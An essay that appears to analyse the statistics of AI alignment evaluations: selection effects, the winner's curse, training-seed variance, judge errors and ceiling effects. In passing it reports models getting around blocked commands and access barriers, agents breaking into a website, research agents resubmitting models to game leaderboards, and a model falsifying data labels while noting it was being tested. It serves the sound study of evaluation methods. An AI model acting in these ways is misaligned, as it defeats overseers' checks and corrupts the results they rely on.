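GPT-5.5 did not seem better than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on this test. It scored higher in three categories and lower in six, though OpenAI traced one of the lower scores to translation requests that did not break its rules. OpenAI calls the two models on par. If the selection of prompts favoured GPT-5.5, it was actually slightly worse than GPT-5.4. Tests on ordinary traffic are consistent with this. When OpenAI had both models continue coding sessions from its own staff, it estimated that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often, though nearly always in minor ways. Those sessions came from both GPT-5.4 and an early version of GPT-5.5, so neither model benefited from a test drawn only from the other's work. On ordinary ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.5 was more deceptive in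 some ways and less in others. OpenAI warns that these traffic estimates have their own biases.

The case that GPT-6 Astra improved is much stronger. In the simulation of internal coding work, which did not select tasks for their failures, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also reports other tests that address parts of the problem:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | How OpenAI built it |
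|---|---|---|---|
| Getting around a blocked command | 5% | 0% | After Astra's training |
| Getting around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% | After Astra's training |
| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% | Deliberately ambiguous tasks |
| Attacking a planted shortcut in very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% | After a real incident |

Building a test after training prevents the model from learning it but doesn't prevent selection, because the people who wrote the tests knew how Sol behaved and may have chosen situations in which it did badly. The hacking test is the clearest case, since OpenAI developed it after its agents broke into the website Hugging Face while working on similar problems. A separate attacker, which played no part in producing Astra's training data, wrote half of the fixed jailbreaks. These jailbreaks test whether Astra's resistance extends beyond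 the attacks it trained on, but if that attacker also targeted past models, its prompts still favour Astra.

Adaptive attacks avoid this problem. In another of OpenAI's tests, the attacker talked with each model and adjusted its approach to the replies, so Astra faced attacks fitted to Astra. It still did better than earlier models. In the office test, Sol's two sibling models, Luna and Terra, had harmful outcomes in 19.7% and 13.5% of cases, so the tasks were not hard for Sol alone. This is somewhat reassuring, but the three models probably share many weaknesses.

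Whether selection alone can explain gaps this large depends on the new model's overall failure rate. If its failures are unrelated to the old model's, it will fail on the selected prompts at that overall rate. In the flattery test that is 20%, compared with 43% for the old model, so a gap of more than 23 points must reflect at least some real improvement unless the two models' failures are negatively correlated. But serious misbehaviour is very rare in ordinary use, and when the overall rate is close to zero, selection could in principle produce almost any gap, including 55% against 0%. A large gap is therefore convincing only alongside evidence from unselected cases.

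For Astra, the coding simulation provides that evidence. It shows a fall of about half, compared with 70% to 100% for the tests in the table. Selection would produce this pattern, but so might differences between the behaviours that the tests measure. Most likely, Astra did improve and some of the targeted tests exaggerate by how much.

### Picking the best of many interventions

Teams also select among interventions. They try many training recipes, keep the one that scores best and report its score. Because luck helped that recipe win, its score is usually better than its true performance, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

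Suppose a team tries 20 useless recipes on the flattery test, with one generation per prompt. Every model has a true average of 20%, and each measured average has a standard error of 1.7 points. The lowest of 20 such averages is typically about 1.9 standard errors below the true average, so the best recipe will seem to have cut flattery by about 3.2 points. With ten generations per prompt, the false gain would be about 1 point.

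If training runs also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will seem 4.9 points better. New generations from the same checkpoint would reduce this to 2.9 points. That gain remains because the checkpoint is better than average, but the recipe didn't cause it, so training again with a new seed would remove it.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied this in prompt tuning, where a program tries many instructions for the same model and keeps the best. In one simulation, every candidate had the same true score of 59.6% on a test of 500 questions. The team compared a system that had tried many candidates with one that had tried only three:

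| Identical candidates tried | Overstatement of the best score | How often this system beat the one with three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76% |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 94% |

Ordinary confidence intervals don't solve the problem because they are centred on the inflated score. In a related simulation with 50 identical candidates, the winner's 95% interval contained the true score only 49% of the time, and every interval that missed was entirely above the true score.

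Their remedy, SIREN, starts after the search has produced a fixed shortlist. It splits a separate pool of questions in half, uses one half to give each candidate a weight that rises with its score, and measures the weighted average score on the other half. It repeats this with new splits and averages the results. Since no answer affects both a candidate's weight and its measured score in the same split, luck has no systematic effect. In the simulation with identical candidates, SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points.

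On real mathematics and law questions, the winners' scores averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference that Zhang and colleagues used, depending on the subject and the search method. But with the main settings, a candidate gets only about 10% more weight in the reference than one scoring 10 points lower. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, and the best candidate should beat it. When the researchers instead used a target that matched the rule of picking the best, the overstatement was only 0.22 points. That figure may be somewhat low, because the calculation treats the observed differences between candidates as real. Still, it suggests that the winner's curse can be small when candidates truly differ, the shortlist has ten entries or fewer, and the test has over 1,000 questions.

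Automated research greatly increases the number of attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. For each kind, the agents competed for the highest score on three to five tests, and the winning method was the best of roughly 150.

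The researchers mostly scored the winners on tests that had played no part in the selection. For each kind of misbehaviour, they kept one additional test hidden from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this test in all ten cases, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods had no effect. The researchers then used the hidden tests to choose among the leading methods, which made those tests part of the selection. They therefore judged the chosen methods with a different test, Petri, in which an AI auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

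The winner's curse affects Chen and colleagues' comparison with human researchers more. The agents' best methods beat the best of 30 human ideas on all seven problems the humans worked on, but the agents had about 150 tries per problem and the humans about four. In the flattery test with one generation per prompt, the best of 150 useless recipes would seem to cut flattery by 4.5 points and the best of four by 1.7. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' number is "biased upwards" and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Scoring the best method from each side on the hidden tests would have been fairer.

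Some of the agents exploited the effect deliberately. A monitor caught 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of the 39 the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A resubmission of an already effective method reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a reported result.

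### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy deals with all three sources of false improvement:

| Remedy | Luck in the old model's answers | Real weaknesses of the old model | Luck of the winning intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected prompts | Removes it | Removes them | Does not help |
| Second baseline | Removes it | Does not help | Does not help |
| Control arm with sham fine-tuning | Removes it | Removes the part that any fine-tuning would cause | Does not help |
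| Simulated null | Estimates it if the spread of true rates is known | Estimates them if the correlation is also known | Estimates it if the noise is known |
| New test for the winner | Does not help | Does not help | Removes it |

Unselected prompts are the best protection, but a team needs many of them when failures are rare. With one generation per prompt, it needs roughly 4,700 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of a 1% failure rate, and 47,000 for a 0.1% rate. A team can use fewer prompts by testing all the known failures plus a random sample of the other prompts, then weighting the results. In the flattery test, it could use the 80 failures and 80 of the 320 passes, and count each pass four times. With new generations from both models, this correctly gives a failure rate of 20% for each.

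If nobody recorded the passes, the team can collect failures from both models in the same way and test both models on both sets. If the models were equally good, each would look worse on its own failures, and the two biases would cancel. If the old model does worse even on the new model's failures, it is almost certainly worse overall.

A control arm accounts for something a second baseline misses, because sham fine-tuning also shifts a model's weak spots. Suppose any fine-tuning lowers the correlation between the model's true failure rates and the original's to 0.9. On the 80 selected prompts, an intervention with no specific benefit would then average 41%, which looks like a 2-point improvement over the original model's 43%. The sham copy would also average 41%, so comparing the two would correctly show no benefit. A fine-tuning experiment can include this control, but there is no obvious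 sham version of a whole new generation of models.

ANCOVA can also correct for selection if the team picked the prompts purely by their observed baseline, but it needs untreated prompts for comparison. Without them, a simulated null may be the only option, in which the team calculates what an unchanged model would score on the selected prompts and measures improvement from that score. If flattery on the 80 prompts falls from 100% to 40% after an intervention, the relevant baseline is the 43% expected from an unchanged model, and the 3-point difference is well within the noise.

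That calculation depends on the spread of the true failure rates, which can't be estimated from one generation per prompt. The same 400 answers would be equally likely whether every prompt had a true failure rate of 20% or a fifth of the prompts always failed and the rest never did. An unchanged model would fail again on 20% of the 80 failed prompts in the first case and on all of them in the second. To tell these cases apart, the team needs at least two generations from each prompt in the original, unselected test.

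## Whether generations or training runs set the margin of error

With one training run, the flattery test had a margin of error of 1.5 points for the checkpoint and 4.2 points for the training method. Researchers disagree about which margin an evaluation should report, partly because they use the results for different purposes.

An evaluator who certifies a model before release needs only the smaller margin, since users will get the same weights the evaluator tested. A claim that a method reduces flattery needs the larger margin because it covers checkpoints that nobody has trained yet.

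The margin of error is wider for a developer who plans to use a published method only once. Five training runs estimate the method's average effect to within 2.1 points, but the developer's own run may turn out better or worse than average, so the margin for that run is 4.4 points. Even with unlimited published runs, it would still be 3.9 points.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, divides the cases similarly. It accepts a single seed for measurements such as training speed, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy or a claim that a method is stable. Its general rule is less safe, because it allows a single seed when the spread between prompts and between settings within one trial shows that seeds can't matter much. That spread is nearly worthless as evidence about training seeds, since one run can give very consistent answers and still differ from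 the next run.

### The same fine-tuning with five seeds

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured both kinds of variation in a safety test. They were studying the known tendency of fine-tuning on harmless material to make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, each with 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They trained each of the four model-dataset combinations with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then gave each checkpoint 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used a judge model to measure the share that the checkpoint fulfilled.

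Fine-tuning raised this share substantially for both models on both datasets, so the direction of the effect was clear despite run-to-run variation. Its size was less certain. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Fraser and colleagues attribute that gap to the seed, but they sampled these answers at temperature 0.7, so generation noise contributed too. If each checkpoint answered the prompts once, the noise had a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points, and five scores that differed only by noise would typically span 4.6 points or less. The 9-point span suggests a total standard deviation of about 3.9 points, which implies a standard deviation of at least 3.3 points between training runs. Because this was the widest of 20 such spans, it overstates the typical variation.

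Fraser and colleagues also found that, on average, the Llama checkpoints fulfilled more harmful requests at temperature 0.7 than at 0. But the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that a team with a single run could easily have found the opposite.

As a control, the researchers had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers, again with five seeds. The resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers. Those trained on the Dolly questions were slightly safer than the untouched model after one pass through the data, and slightly less safe by the end of training. The researchers conclude that the damage comes mainly from the content or format of new training data rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning.

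That conclusion is probably right, but the control doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar content from the effect of larger weight changes. A model already gives high probability to its own answers, so training on them tends to change its weights less. Answers from a different model with equally good safety training would be a useful second control.

Five seeds also provide little evidence about other base models. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca with five seeds, it became *safer* on average. OpenAI's fine-tuning service runs its own safety checks, so the researchers could not tell what caused the improvement.

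The choice between one training run on each of five base models and five runs on one base model depends on the claim. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) puts the standard deviation of safety behaviour at about 2.7 points between base models and 2.1 points between seeds of the later training. With those figures, one run on each of five base models would estimate the average for models of that kind with a standard error of 1.5 points. Five runs on one base model would estimate that average with a standard error of 2.9 points, but would estimate the average for that base model alone with a standard error of 0.9 points. These figures are for the level of safety, and the *change* in safety may vary less between models.

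### A seed that cost seven points

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, came across run-to-run variation late in their project. They were fine-tuning models to reason in Greek, and accuracy was not improving. They spent several weeks treating this as a training-data problem and built five more datasets. Then they retrained one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B twice more, changing only the seed, and tested all three models on the same 1,000 questions with greedy decoding.

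| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The usual margin of error for a test of this size is 3.4 points, which covers only variation from the choice of questions. The scores ranged over 7.7 points on identical questions, more than any difference between datasets or recipes that the researchers were trying to explain.

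Logic makes up a third of the average and accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points lost with seed 43 (the gap between the top two rows). A single change in how a model answers can cause such a drop. In one case, changing the seed made a model start answering "unknown", which cut the share of true statements it labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate from the standard deviation of 4.4 points that they would need 11 training runs per method for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Both were more than their budget allowed. These numbers are rough because the standard deviation comes from only three runs. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, which means the 6.3-point effect could require anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs per method.

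The calculation also assumes that results across runs follow a bell curve, but two of these runs were nearly identical and one collapsed. If collapses are the main problem, researchers need to know how often they happen, and one collapse in three runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

Other measurements hardly varied. All three versions almost always reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. A team therefore can't measure run-to-run variation on one behaviour and assume it applies to another. An intervention might reduce flattery equally in every run but have very different effects on refusals from one run to the next.

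One accuracy effect held up when each training run was treated as one observation. The project had trained 15 versions of Qwen, six only on examples with written reasoning and nine also on examples without it. The six averaged 73.6 and the nine 66.7, and a permutation test gives p = 0.0008. But the runs also used different versions of the dataset. When the researchers shuffled labels only within each version, just 16 arrangements were possible and p rose to 0.125. The difference is plausible, and a planned set of runs with balanced datasets could settle whether it is real.

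### How much seeds matter elsewhere

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports much smaller variation after training a mathematics model three times and repeatedly testing fixed checkpoints. The last column below applies Kirouane and Petrocheilos's formula to a 5-point difference between two methods.

| Study | Standard deviation between training runs | Standard deviation when one checkpoint repeats the test | Runs per method to detect 5 points |
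|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, Greek reasoning | 4.4 points | Not reported (greedy decoding) | 17 |
| *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, safety | 2.1 points | 0.15 points | 4 |
| *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, mathematics | 0.3 points | 0.2 to 1.2 points | 1 |

In the mathematics study, generation noise contributes at least as much error as the training seed, so more generations would help as much as more runs. In the safety study, the variance between seeds is about 200 times the sampling variance, so extra generations would barely narrow the margin of error for a claim about the method. The 2-point figure assumed for the flattery test is close to the safety result. The bottom row's single run is enough only if the team already knows that runs hardly vary, which it can't learn from that one run.

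Large effects need few training runs in any field. *DACE* (2026) trained its own safety method and an earlier one, MAGIC, on Qwen2.5-7B with three seeds each. The main differences in safety were ten to a hundred times the spread between seeds. With three runs per method, a gap of ten standard deviations gives a p-value below 0.001. The paper attributes the small differences in general ability between the two methods to seed noise.

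There is less data on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples such as insecure code makes a model misbehave broadly. Kaplan's two training runs on harmful medical advice gave nearly the same drop, which suggests a stable effect. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeated its experiments with three seeds and reports the mean. This is more precise than a single run, but readers also need the three separate results to see how much they differed.

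### When retraining costs too much

Researchers who lack the compute for more training runs sometimes resample answers instead. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained seven models to give safe but more helpful replies to sensitive questions. Each model rewrote its own answers using ethical guidelines and then trained on the rewritten versions. Retraining every model with several seeds exceeded their computing budget, so they sampled new answers to 50 prompts five times from two of the trained models and had a judge compare each answer with the original model's reply. The win rate varied by a few points. They state that this resampling "does not substitute for multi-seed retraining".

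That is the right way to describe it, and the omission hardly matters for their main result, because no plausible variation between seeds would reverse it. The judge preferred the trained Llama 3.1 8B in 89.7% of cases and the original in 9.1%.

The omission matters much more when they compare learning from a model's own rewritten answers with learning from a larger model's. These are the win rates over the original model for four of the models:

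| Model | Trained on its own rewritten answers | Trained on the larger model's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.7% | 83.4% | 6.3 points |
| Phi-4 | 64.5% | 74.2% | −9.7 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.0% | 63.8% | 20.2 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 62.4% | 58.1% | 4.3 points |

If training runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a 95% margin of error of 5.5 points from run-to-run variation alone. With the Greek study's standard deviation of 4.4 points, the margin is 12.2 points, and only the result for Qwen3.5 9B exceeds it. Manoranjan and colleagues report p-values for individual prompts, but these apply only to the particular checkpoints they trained. The table supports their cautious conclusion that a model's own answers are competitive training material, but it does not support ranking the two sources of training material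 for each model.

### Why fixed settings still give different results

Rounding differences can change a model's answers even at temperature 0, as Horace He's experiment showed. The type of hardware can matter too. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) ran the same model on two types of Nvidia chip and found different scores for the same items, even though the study read the answer probabilities directly instead of sampling. Although the differences were tiny, Laubrock compared each result only with a baseline from the same run.

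Rounding differences also accumulate during training, because each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced. *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping* (2026) reports that the final weights of two training runs with matching settings differed by about 2% of the distance that training had moved them, and attributes the difference to the graphics processors. A fixed seed therefore doesn't guarantee that another team can reproduce a checkpoint exactly.

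Using the same sampling seed for two checkpoints doesn't reliably cancel their noise either. In that study, two checkpoints agreed on 69% to 88% of items with a shared seed and on 66% to 82% without one, which the paper treats as no clear advantage. This is unsurprising, since after the first token that differs, the two checkpoints are continuing different text.

### Errors that every run repeats

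A result can appear in every training run and still be misinterpreted. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that fine-tuning lowered scores on commonsense questions by 3.0 points, with a drop in all 12 versions they trained. If fine-tuning had no effect on the score, all 12 independent runs would show a drop only about once in 4,000 attempts. The researchers attributed the drop to forgotten knowledge. But when they asked 300 of the questions again and requested only the letter of the answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the models without fine-tuning. The original drop came from the way long answers affected the score, so more training runs would have reproduced it without revealing the mistake.

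The scoring program caused a much larger error. The prompts asked for the final answer on a separate line, but the program searched the whole response and accepted the last option mentioned. If a model gave the right answer and then explained why another option was wrong, the program could mark the response wrong. On one set of questions, this created a false advantage of 29.8 points for the fine-tuned model, 18 times the standard error. The researchers changed the program to read the requested line first, and they now report how often that line is missing.

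Language-model judges can fail in a similar way when fine-tuning changes the style of answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on several tasks and gave them 1,840 harmful or unsafe prompts. Models trained on multiple-choice science questions often answered with a single letter, whatever the prompt. The judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter can't help anyone do harm. Measured harmfulness rose as the answers became less coherent, so models that had lost ability appeared less safe.

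The problem also affects coherent answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested models trained on Alpaca, which seldom produced nonsense, and compared Llama Guard with the judge supplied with SORRY-Bench. Llama Guard checks for harmful content and the SORRY-Bench judge checks for compliance with the request, and their scores did not rise and fall together. Fraser and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fine-tuned Llama that was asked for insults to use on a relative. It replied with a mild remark about the economy, which the judge counted as fulfilling the request.

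These errors affect a change score because they differ between the two rounds. If a judge catches a share *s* of true failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable answers, then:

observed failure rate = *s* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Suppose fine-tuning cuts the true rate of flattery from 20% to 15% and makes the model's answers shorter. The judge catches 90% of flattery both before and after training, but it wrongly flags 2% of answers without flattery before training and 6% afterwards. The observed rate falls from 19.6% to 18.6%, which hides four fifths of the improvement. Using more prompts, generations or training runs would make the estimate of the 1-point fall more precise, but it would not recover the other 4 points.

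A team that knows *s* and *f* for each round can correct the scores by solving the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This requires people to label answers from both rounds. The correction also adds uncertainty, since estimating *f* from 200 good answers after training would alone add a margin of about 3.3 points. It may take less work to check first whether the judge's errors matter. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* moved the score at which an answer counts as misaligned from 50 to 90. The misalignment rates changed, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same for all four models and three tasks. The choice of cutoff is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the judge could still be misreading the answers altogether.

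New seeds also leave the training examples unchanged. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once. When the researchers evened out a superficial feature of the data while preserving its meaning, the models again cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. By contrast, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. A team studying this effect may therefore learn more from a second, independently written dataset than from a sixth seed.

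Training runs also share the wording of the test. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions, which had been further trained to act as assistants, whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The score, *d′*, measures how well a model tells the two apart, and is zero when it can't. The six pairs of models and three sets of texts gave 18 comparisons, each run with three wordings of the prompt. Post-training lowered *d′* by 0.29 on average, and the average fall was similar for each wording. But *d′* fell under all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

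Placing the question before the text instead of after it reversed the direction of the change for two of the six model families. The average change across families was then no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16), although its size had hardly changed. Laubrock concludes that the decline is a property of the average over models and prompts. A team that tested one of these models with one wording could have reported an improvement, and repeating the test would have produced the same result.

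## How scores near 0 or 100% distort change

Laubrock's *d′* has no upper limit, but most alignment tests report a percentage, and a well-behaved model may score close to 0 or 100% before any intervention. This creates three problems. First, the test may have no room to show an improvement. Second, random noise becomes smaller in percentage points but larger relative to the few failures that remain. Third, a gain of one point may not mean the same thing at 98% as at 50%. Researchers call distortions near the top of a scale ceiling effects and those near the bottom floor effects. For an alignment test, the name depends only on whether the test counts passes or failures.

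### Tests with no room left

Suppose a checkpoint flatters the user in only 1% of its answers, and a team gives it 400 prompts with one generation each. About four answers will fail by flattering the user. In an exact McNemar test, five improvements with no losses give p = 0.06, and six give p = 0.03. Even an intervention that eliminated flattery would therefore show a significant effect only if the baseline had at least six failures. About four times in five, it will have fewer.

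In recent system cards, OpenAI introduced harder test conversations about disallowed content because its models had "relatively saturated" the standard ones, and it replaced a jailbreak test based on the public benchmark StrongREJECT with a harder one. With GPT-6 Astra, it also dropped two saturated tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page.

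A ceiling can be far below 100%. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, as "approaching a noise ceiling". A noise ceiling is the point at which errors and disagreements in a test's own grading prevent further gains. These are the scores for four models, adjusted for the length of their answers:

| Model | HealthBench Consensus | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
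|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.6 | 57.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.5 | 58.3 | 64.7 |

The middle column has barely moved, although it is more than 40 points below the maximum. A flat score could also mean that the models have stopped improving at whatever the test measures. OpenAI's main evidence against this is that gains on HealthBench Professional, a newer test built around clinicians' work, have been much better than gains on the older test at predicting gains on other tests it kept separate. That supports using the newer test, but it doesn't show where the older test's ceiling is.

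When one model has a perfect score, the next can only match it or do worse. In OpenAI's tests with difficult conversations, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 100% on extremism, and GPT-5.5 then scored 92.5%. OpenAI describes most of the declines in these results as not statistically significant. Whether this decline is significant depends on the number of conversations. If OpenAI marked each conversation once as a pass or a fail, the smallest test that can produce 92.5% has 40 conversations and three failures, which gives p = 0.25. With 80 conversations and six failures, p would be 0.03. A saturated test can still reveal a decline, which is a reason to keep running it.

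### Less noise, but fewer failures

Because sampling noise vanishes at 0 and 100%, it is easy to conclude that scores near the limits are especially precise. In percentage points they are, but the failure rate shrinks faster than its standard error does. With 1,000 independent generations:

| True failure rate | Standard error | Standard error as a share of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 points | 3% |
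| 10% | 0.9 points | 9% |
| 1% | 0.3 points | 31% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 100% |

With 1,000 generations per round, a team would easily detect a drop in the failure rate from 50% to 25%, but would usually miss a drop from 1% to 0.5%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the team would see no failures in 37% of rounds.

The ordinary 95% interval is also unreliable near 0 or 100%. By a formula from Bowyer and colleagues, an interval based on 300 generations extends below zero, an impossible failure rate, when there are one to three failures. When there are no failures, the interval has zero width. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals avoid both problems.

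### The same change on different scales

The log-odds used in logistic models have no upper or lower limit. Adding 1 to the log-odds of passing multiplies the odds (the pass rate divided by the failure rate) by about 2.7. This raises a pass rate of 50% to 73%, one of 90% to 96%, and one of 99% to 99.6%. If an intervention had this effect on three models with those starting rates, the weakest model would gain about 37 times as many percentage points as the strongest.

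The choice of scale can also reverse a ranking. Suppose fine-tuning raises one model's pass rate from 50 to 60% and another's from 95 to 97%:

| Pass rate | Gain in points | Share of failures removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 95% to 97% | 2 | 40% | 1.7 |

Measured in points, the intervention worked better on the first model. By either of the other measures, it worked better on the second.

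Statisticians call a difference between two effects an interaction, and psychologists have known for decades that many interactions depend on the scale. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger under one condition than under another. Whether people forget faster under that condition depends on the curve linking the quality of a memory to the probability of a correct answer. Loftus drew four possible curves and applied them to the same recall data. With two of the curves, people forget faster under the condition with the larger drop. With the third, they forget equally fast under both conditions, and with the fourth, they forget faster under the condition with the smaller drop.

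Only some interactions hold under every such change of scale. If fine-tuning makes one model flatter less and another flatter more, which Loftus calls a crossover interaction, no rescaling that keeps the scores in order can make the two effects equal. A claim that both models improved but one improved more is much weaker, because it assumes that equal steps on the chosen scale mean equal changes. The parallel-trends assumption behind change scores has the same weakness, because two failure rates that start at different levels and fall by the same number of percentage points generally won't fall by the same amount in log-odds.

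Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, found that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of the problem 33 years later. In their example of a 100 km car journey, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, even though none of these speeds is near a limit. In their view, ceiling and floor effects are just the most visible cases of a more general problem with scales, so avoiding scores near 0 and 100% does not solve it.

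If a single failure rate rises on one of these scales, it rises on all of them, but an average over prompts can rise on one scale and fall on another. Suppose one prompt's failure rate drops from 50% to 40% and another's rises from 1% to 3%. The average failure rate falls by 4 percentage points, but the average log-odds of failure rise.

### Points or ratios

The case for using percentage points is that they reflect the number of failures prevented. If 1,000 people each ask one question, raising the success rate from 50 to 60% prevents 100 failures, and raising it from 95 to 97% prevents 20. Loftus's argument rests on the assumption that researchers care about the percentage of correct answers only for what it reveals about memory. An alignment team also cares about the failures themselves, whatever disposition in the model produces them.

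When scores are near 0 or 100%, a large change can look trivial in percentage points. In OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The gain is only 3.6 percentage points, but the share of attacks that succeeded fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The same shift in log-odds would take a model from resisting 50% of attacks to resisting 95%.

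Even when the aim is to count harms, the ratio can be the better measure, because the count depends on how often someone tries. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 98% at the old rate to 19% at the new one, a drop of 79 points, compared with 3.6 points for a single attempt.

The factor of 18 probably overstates how much better Astra resists unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI trained Astra against its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used GPT-Red's evaluations for this test. In a separate benchmark of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three.

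The argument for log-odds assumes that a checkpoint has some underlying tendency to flatter, and that fine-tuning shifts this tendency by a similar amount whether flattery is common or rare. This is a reasonable working assumption, and it may explain why the same training moves a weak model by 20 points and a strong one by two. But nobody has shown that log-odds are the right scale for dispositions in language models, and the interventions would rank differently on another scale.

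When failure rates differ between prompts, an odds ratio also depends on whether it is calculated for individual prompts or from the averages. Suppose fine-tuning halves the odds of failure on every prompt in the flattery test, and the average failure rate falls from 20% to 13%. The odds calculated from the averages then fall by only 40%, and both odds ratios are correct. A failure ratio does not have this problem, since cutting every failure rate by a quarter also cuts the average by a quarter.

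Percentage points are usually the better measure for deciding whether to release a model, provided that the team counts whole attacks or whole days of use where those matter more than single answers. The failure ratio is more informative for comparing interventions on models with different baselines, and it nearly equals the odds ratio when failures are rare. A claim that one intervention changed a model's disposition more than another should hold on both scales.

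### Zero observed failures

A test with no failures leaves open how often the model would fail in a longer test. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

For 0 failures in 300 trials, the bound is 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without complications. The rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while the Wilson interval splits it between two sides and gives an upper limit of 1.3% for the same data.

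Even with a failure rate bounded at 1%, a model could fail many times in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a deployed model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its evaluators tried. At a million queries a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures.

Tests of Astra by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research show how easily a small test can miss a rare failure. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had stopped after 300 runs, it would have had a 60% chance of seeing no falsification. When the prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound at 0.015%, accounting only for chance. Apollo does not treat such low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because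 the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested.

The rule of three also requires independent trials. Ten generations from each of 30 prompts make 300 trials, but if each prompt either always fails or never does, they count as only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound for other prompts of the same kind is about 10%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm as well as how many patients it followed. For a language model, that means asking what share of failures the judge catches. If the judge misses half of them, the bound for 0 failures in 300 independent trials doubles to 2%.

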